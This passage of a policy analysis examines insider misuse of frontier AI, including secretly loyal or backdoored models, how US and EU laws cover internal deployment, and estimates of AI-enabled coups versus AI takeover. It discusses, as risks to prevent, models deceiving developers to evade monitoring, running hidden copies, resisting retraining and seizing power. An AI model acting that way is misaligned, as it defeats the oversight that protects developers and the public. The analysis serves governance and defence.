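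Even the broad reading would do little about insider misuse, because some of these texts deal with different harms. In one of the report's examples, a proposed Washington State ban on algorithmic discrimination would cover a company that uses its own AI to assign tasks to its engineers.

Stix and colleagues also looked at how American law treats other dangerous products before anyone sells them. Nobody may possess Ebola virus, for example, without registering with the federal health department. Applicants must submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. The new AI laws in California and New York require no government check on an engineer who has access to a helpful-only model, no matter how much information about viruses the model can provide.

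### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California State Legislature, 2025), defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. A company has to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model in this sense.

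The law requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties". These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Kwon and Casper point out that the office receives only summaries and has no independent way to verify them.

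The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most insider misuse. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". An engineer who directs the model through an attack on a rival provides that oversight herself, so her attack would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it did. The definition doesn't list coups, although it might cover some ways of carrying one out.

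Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company that discovers an engineer's backdoor before it causes harm would usually not have to report it. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. That might cover a secret loyalty planted by an engineer. But if the chief executive had ordered the secret loyalty, the company could argue that the model was deceiving customers, not its developer.

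SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework or a materially false statement about following it. If a company promises in its framework that two people will review every change to the weights, an executive who skips the review puts the company in breach. But for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is only about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

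### Whistleblowers in California

SB 53's whistleblower protections are the part of the law most likely to expose a dishonest executive. A company may not punish a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to deal with it. If the employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

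Large companies must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This partly fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which does not specify who should receive a complaint about the chief executive.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A post-training engineer who is ordered to plant a loyalty in a model may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still allows her to report violations of SB 53. The definition of a covered employee does not mention contractors. The protection also does not list journalists or outside testers such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so it might not have helped in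 a dispute like the one at OpenAI in October 2026.

An employee who discovers a secret loyalty in a model might struggle to show that it could lead to 50 deaths, but would probably find it easier to show that the company had violated its published framework or lied about it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The definitions of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are nearly identical to California's, so they exclude the same kinds of insider misuse.

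The new text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), is stricter in some respects. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. Companies need the regulator's agreement to send summaries of internal risk less often than every three months. The regulator, an office in the state's financial services department, may also add its own reporting requirements. But the law does not protect whistleblowers, which is a serious weakness when an executive is responsible for the misuse.

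New York also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years. These names could help auditors list the people a model might be secretly loyal to. A publicly traded company only has to name owners of at least half its shares, so a chief executive who controls the company with a smaller stake would not have to be named.

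A federal bill introduced the day Newsom signed SB 53 would go further than that law by letting the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights, Kwon and Casper report. Auditors need these to look for a planted loyalty, but officials would have to know which company to ask for them. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody.

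### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market" from "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier companies build, mention only placing them on the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment.

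The argument for coverage that he finds most persuasive is that staff usually use a model as part of a system that includes software tools and permissions, and a company that gives its staff such a system is putting it into service. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model that its developer has built into such a system as placed on the market, so the rules for models would apply.

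The same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, provided that the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could hardly claim this exception for an agent that writes most of the code for its next commercial model.

The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers models built for safety experiments but not models that speed up commercial development. On their reading, a helpful-only model kept purely for safety research might be exempt, although it would be among the most useful to a dishonest insider.

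Companies can show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also choose another method, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter deals with insiders much more directly than the American laws do. Companies that sign it agree to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. They also agree to test staff integrity periodically and check training data for signs of tampering, or to use other measures that achieve the same aims.

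These measures support a commitment to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They might stop an engineer from altering a model, but they would do little to stop her from using it for a private project through her normal account. The Code also requires companies to consider risks such as large cyberattacks and the manipulation of whole populations, both of which an insider could cause. A seizure of power is not among the four risks it names.

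The Code recommends that a board committee oversee these risks and that the senior executive who monitors them not also run research or products. An engineer would then be able to take a complaint to someone other than her own managers. The Code treats a ban on retaliation as one sign of a healthy culture, and a separate EU directive protects whistleblowers.

Companies that sign the Code must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model they place on the market, including its system prompt and its role in developing other models. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect the office to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents such as major security breaches.

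The table assesses what each rule would probably reveal if a company complied with it.

| Rule | Employee's misuse | Executive's misuse |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: summaries of internal risk | Neither law requires individual cases | Unlikely, because his own company writes them |
| California and New York: incident reports | Rarely, and only after serious harm in most cases | Even less likely, since he may have authorised the change |
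| California: whistleblower protection | Possibly, if a colleague knows | Best chance, if a colleague knows |
| New York: ownership statements | No | No, but they name some possible beneficiaries |
| EU Code: checks on staff and training data | Some tampering | Unlikely if the people checking report to him |
| EU Code: reports on released models | Unlikely | Perhaps a slant written into the system prompt |
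| EU Code: incident reports | Serious breaches that the company detects | Unlikely |

### What companies could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, proposes more specific disclosures. The proposal covers models that are also on sale if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data, and it groups the information under four headings.

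| Category | Examples of what companies would disclose | How it could help against insider misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, share of internal computing, large differences from public models | Indicates how much an insider gains over a customer |
| Usage | Tasks, time that models work without supervision, share of training changes that experts review | Shows how easily someone could slip in a change |
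| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, logging, attempts to defeat the safeguards | Shows whether misuse would leave a record |
| Governance | Banned uses, rules for staff, number and seniority of people with access | Shows who could misuse a model and what restrains them |

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Companies would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted testers. To limit the burden, they prioritise four disclosures: how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards apply, which worrying model behaviours the company watches for, and how much of the training process human experts review.

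The last of these is very relevant to secret loyalties. But the short list omits the number of people with access and the rules for staff, which are the most useful facts for judging insider misuse. A company could easily report an approximate number of users.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but they think companies have little reason to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can use later. This argument is less convincing when an executive is already hiding something. Direct testing provides better evidence. When David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, he found several new vulnerabilities.

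### Government auditors with interests of their own

Government audits could provide some of the missing verification, but officials may want a model that is loyal to them. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that every American institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to check models for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the president or another senior official.

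The executive branch also has a great deal of influence over AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other departments control chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that a company hoping for a contract could bias its model in officials' favour without being asked.

Their historical example is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court called this unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The case shows that officials might pressure technology companies, but it is not evidence that any official has asked for a secret loyalty.

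State law would offer limited help, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving its former Office of Technology Assessment. The team would test whether models used in government are loyal to anyone in the executive branch, and it would report to Congress. Until then, they want independent researchers to audit the commercial versions, which many officials also use.

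The interim plan is weak because most independent researchers can only converse with a model, which rarely reveals a narrow loyalty. A congressional team would need access to the model's weights and training data, and it might be less independent when the president's party controlled Congress. Several auditors who answer to different authorities would be safer than one.

Auditors need to be able to read a model's weights and training data but not to change them, so an audit doesn't have to give an official the means to plant a loyalty in the model. A dishonest auditor could still ignore a loyalty or reveal how to evade the tests, which is another reason to have more than one auditor. Companies might welcome this arrangement, since an executive under pressure from an official to plant a loyalty could reply that somebody else's auditors would find it.

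## How serious is the risk compared with AI takeover?

How much effort should go into preventing insider misuse depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Small misuse has already happened several times, so past cases give a rough idea of its likelihood. No company leader has staged a coup with AI, so estimates of how likely that is rely on argument.

### What the known cases can predict

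Five cases of actual or alleged misuse by people with authorised access became public between October 2024 and October 2026: two at xAI and one each at ByteDance, Anthropic and OpenAI. If all five accounts are right and such cases keep becoming public at random at the same average rate, about 2.5 a year, the chance of at least one more within a year is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. The true number of cases is probably higher than five.

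This calculation doesn't work for coups. An engineer can edit a system prompt with her normal permissions, but an executive who wanted to seize a country would need much more capable models and probably weapons that run on them, so a hundred more edited prompts would barely change the odds of a coup.

### What Davidson's 10% covers

The best-known estimate comes from Tom Davidson, lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, which The Cognitive Revolution republished as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years is about 10%, compared with about 2% from existing political trends without AI.

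His figure includes coups by presidents and generals as well as by company leaders, so his estimate for company insiders alone must be lower. He has not published a breakdown. He told AXRP that a company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, but that the need for secrecy makes a coup technically harder for a company than for a president.

A 10% risk over 30 years averages about 0.35% a year, but Davidson expects most of the danger to be concentrated in a few years, possibly between two presidential elections. He gave no number for the next five years, though he would not rule out a coup in that time. In his example, AI automates AI research within three years, a few people control a superhuman system a year later, and they use it to take power the year after that.

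Davidson also gave AXRP a 10% figure for the United States, with no time limit, and called it "very made up". He thinks it likely that only a few companies will build superhuman AI and that their leaders will use it to gain at least some extra influence. He is less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If each of these last two steps has a 40% chance, the combined chance is 16%, before accounting for the earlier steps. At 20% each it is 4%, and at 60% each it is 36%. While explaining his figure, Davidson wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a president.

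Two other groups have published estimates of related events. The AI Futures Project estimated the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May–June 2026 survey that asked AI experts about authoritarian government and mass deaths.

| Source | Event | Period or assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup in the US by anyone | Next 30 years | About 10% |
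| Davidson, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the US by anyone | None given | About 10% |
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI takeover | None given | About 10% |
| AI Futures Project | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | Humanity avoids an AI takeover | 2% to 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian, up from two | By 2040, if AI progress is rapid | About 25% |
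| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% (2% if progress is slow) |

Only the AI Futures Project's estimate is specifically about company leaders, and the top of its range is ten times the bottom. The survey's figure on authoritarian government would include cases where elected leaders dismantled democracy without a coup or any help from an AI company. Its figure on deaths includes catastrophes that people cause with AI and leaves out takeovers in which few people die, so it is not an estimate of AI takeover.

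These numbers show that some people who have thought about coups take them about as seriously as AI takeover. They are too rough to show which is more likely.

### Would rule by one person be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson claims that a dictatorship might be worse than an AI takeover, even though an AI takeover could kill everyone. He argues that today's models are kinder and more honest than most people, because companies train them to be, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. The piece began as a LessWrong post that he labelled "rough notes".

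But the comparison that matters is between a person and an AI that would actually seize power. Davidson first pictures this as a cut-off, with only those whose values fall below it seizing power. He is much less certain about the values of future AI than about human ones, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose that people's values average 0 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1, that AI's average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that only those below −2 seize power. If both follow a normal distribution, the average human usurper scores about −2.4 and the average AI usurper about −3.6, although AI is better on average. (These numbers are invented.)

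Davidson then argues that a cut-off of this kind is misleading. If an AI seizes power, its developers failed to make it accept limits, but they might still have succeeded in making it care about people. A human who seizes power is probably unusually selfish, and may also be sadistic or want revenge. Davidson adds that an AI capable of taking over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a dictator who followed its advice could avoid them too. On balance, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

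He also gives reasons for doubt. Future models will spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. They might use the future for something people would find worthless. A dictator who felt secure might treat people better than he did while rising to power.

Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* study, made the first of these points in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thinks Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it is hard, and he expects training that rewards results to make alignment harder. AI agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, which is some evidence for his view.

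Another commenter pointed out that almost nobody wants human extinction, while an AI with unpredictable goals might cause it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* explains that an AI loyal to a person is less likely to do so, because that person has to stay alive and probably cares about his family, friends and reputation. Someone in the LessWrong discussion replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed almost everyone if machines could have replaced them. The first commenter answered that survivors could still hope for a better government later.

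That last answer seems right, and it is a good reason to consider AI takeover worse if it would probably cause extinction. The hope would be weaker under a dictator whose AI kept him alive indefinitely and suppressed every revolt. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that rule by even ten people would be better than rule by one, because they would have to compromise and would be less likely to all be psychopaths. He expects company leaders to be more competent dictators than heads of state, though he agreed with the host that an AI that never contradicts a dictator could make him less competent.

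### Could a coup prevent an AI takeover?

Davidson has argued that coups would deserve attention even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on preventing them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's coup report replied that, in that case, a coup might be beneficial. If it ended the race to build AI, humanity would lose 10% of the future's value instead of risking all of it. By this reasoning, such a coup would be worthwhile whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%.

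Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors, agreed that a successful coup would probably mean a lower remaining risk of AI takeover. But he pointed out that anyone attempting a coup has to trust AI with a lot of power. If the AI then hands that power to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. For example, if the chance of an AI takeover were 25% overall but only 5% in the situations where a coup would succeed, a coup that lost 10% of the future's value would avoid an expected loss of only 5%.

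Another participant doubted that a coup would make the world much safer from AI. The race between countries might continue, and a misaligned AI might let the new dictator believe he was in charge while it gathered more power.

### Obedience and refusal

A developer worried about AI takeover wants a model that follows instructions and lets people retrain it or shut it down. But if the model always obeys its developer, it would also help a dishonest executive misuse it. A model that acts on its own values might refuse to help, but it would be dangerous if those values were wrong.

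Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Davidson that a president who wanted a loyal robot army would depend on alignment researchers succeeding, because much of their work aims to get AI to do what a person wants. Davidson replied that better alignment adds less to the risk of a coup than one might think, because the president only has to believe that his robots are loyal. He accepted that alignment research would add to the risk if everyone would otherwise have known that alignment was unsolved, since a sensible plotter would not then trust AI with an army.

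Readers of Forethought's report disagreed about what to build instead. One thought people must always be able to adjust an AI, because otherwise they could never correct a bad choice of values. Another compared requests for help with a coup to requests for help building a bomb, which companies already train models to refuse. But he warned that training a much smarter model to resist every attempt to misuse it would give it more and more values of its own, which would eventually become unsafe unless researchers got better at teaching it good ones.

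Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse to help with a power grab but not to resist legitimate retraining. This seems the best available compromise, as long as someone can stop a dishonest executive from ordering the retraining.

Davidson would like AI systems to follow the law and report suspicious activity to several people. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a government could safely set broad limits on what models do, as long as it did not also make them loyal to the head of state. Filan objected that the law is often unclear. The American constitution, for example, provides for an army and a navy but does not mention an air force. Filan also said that breaking the law sometimes turns out well, as when the American colonies left Britain.

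Before a crisis, an automated army would need answers to such questions as what to do if California declared independence. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of his proposal might make political change too hard. He suggested that the systems could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who joined a coup could bring the army over to their side.

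### Measures that help with both

Most defences against secret loyalties and other insider misuse also help against misaligned AI. Filan suggested transparency, model testing and whistleblower protection, which people worried about misalignment already want, and Davidson agreed that all three would help against coups. Davidson added that monitoring large uses of computing can reveal both insider misuse and misaligned AI, though the people doing it have to look for different things. A misaligned AI might run hidden copies of itself, while an executive's project might have a budget and official approval.

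Checks on leaders could directly reduce the risk of AI takeover. Davidson thinks a misaligned AI might encourage an ambitious leader to seize power and then take it from him. If checks prevent the leader from succeeding, the AI gains nothing by persuading him to try.

He also suggests using AI systems from two companies in the same military robot, one to control it and the other able to shut it down, so that an insider at one company could not take over the robot alone. This would help less against misalignment, because both companies' models might have the same fault.

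The aims of preventing AI takeover and preventing coups conflict most over whether to merge frontier AI development into a single project. Merging would reduce competition, which might leave more time for safety work, but it would also remove the rivals who could expose a plot. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could be safer from coups than the present situation, where little restrains companies or the president, but he prefers several projects under good regulation. Finnveden recommends judging each measure separately, since audits should reduce both risks but some other defences against coups could make AI takeover more likely.

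### The case against worrying much about insiders

The essay on secret loyalties and other hidden goals notes that insiders have money, careers and freedom to lose, so the prospect of punishment can deter them. A misaligned AI may have no such stake. Roughly, punishment works if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds the chance of success multiplied by the gain. The threat of punishment should deter many employees from fraud if somebody checks the logs. It is less reliable against a coup, because the gain is enormous and a successful plotter controls the courts afterwards.

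Filan added that the heads of AI companies already live comfortably, so even a 5% chance that a supposedly loyal AI had goals of its own might deter them. Davidson answered that a company willing to release a powerful model has already accepted some risk of this kind. But he agreed that a plotter would probably want to spread his AI faster than rivals spread theirs, and that a leader who feared misalignment might hesitate.

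Competition and gossip also make secrets hard to keep. Employees move between AI companies and talk to friends elsewhere, and Filan thinks people would hear about it if a company asked its staff to help with a coup. Davidson agrees that such a request would backfire, but he worries about a later time, when the executive can give the work to AI.

Filan also asked whether a weapons manufacturer had ever used its own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no example. The planes need military-trained pilots, and several manufacturers would have to cooperate. He thinks autonomous weapons could remove the need for pilots, and a single dominant AI supplier could remove the need for manufacturers to cooperate. His closest historical case, an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poorer country, is far less extreme than seizing the United States.

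Davidson himself describes other practical obstacles. An army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and an executive's general model would have to help design them all to give him ultimate control. Contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson admits that the task might be impossible.

Seizing power also depends on what other people expect. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that coup plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the new regime. A clever plan is not enough if the soldiers don't believe it will succeed. But the plotters may not need a majority, and in Davidson's example, a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

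Other dangers may be more urgent. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or faults in critical infrastructure. Company insiders could carry out some of those attacks, but so could many more people outside the companies. A reader of Forethought's report was as worried about hackers as about leaders, because a hacker might pose as a trusted employee and alter a model's training code.

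Davidson ranks coups above terrorism and cyberattacks, although he says he hasn't studied the comparison in depth. He argues that few people want to kill everyone and nearly all powerful people support defences against those who do, whereas many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI. This is a reasonable argument about permanent catastrophe, but it gives a company much less reason to put coups ahead of ordinary cyberattacks this year.

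Work on insiders could take people away from these other problems. The effect is small while only about a dozen researchers work full-time on extreme concentration of power, and many of their methods also help against misaligned AI. The concern is stronger inside companies, where the same security staff may have to deal with thieves, runaway AI agents and dishonest colleagues. They have good reason to start with logs and limits on permissions, which help against all three.

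Heavy security could also give leaders more power. Davidson recommends keeping the tests for hidden goals away from the people who train the model, so that they can't teach it to pass. But an executive could use the same secrecy to hide what he was doing from honest colleagues. One LessWrong commenter imagined leaders who used the fear of coups to place their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another replied that very few people can win such a contest and that allies often turn on each other, so almost everyone would do better to help prevent any coup. The first commenter agreed, but noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had kept installing friendly dictators during the Cold War even though the dictators' loyalty was doubtful.
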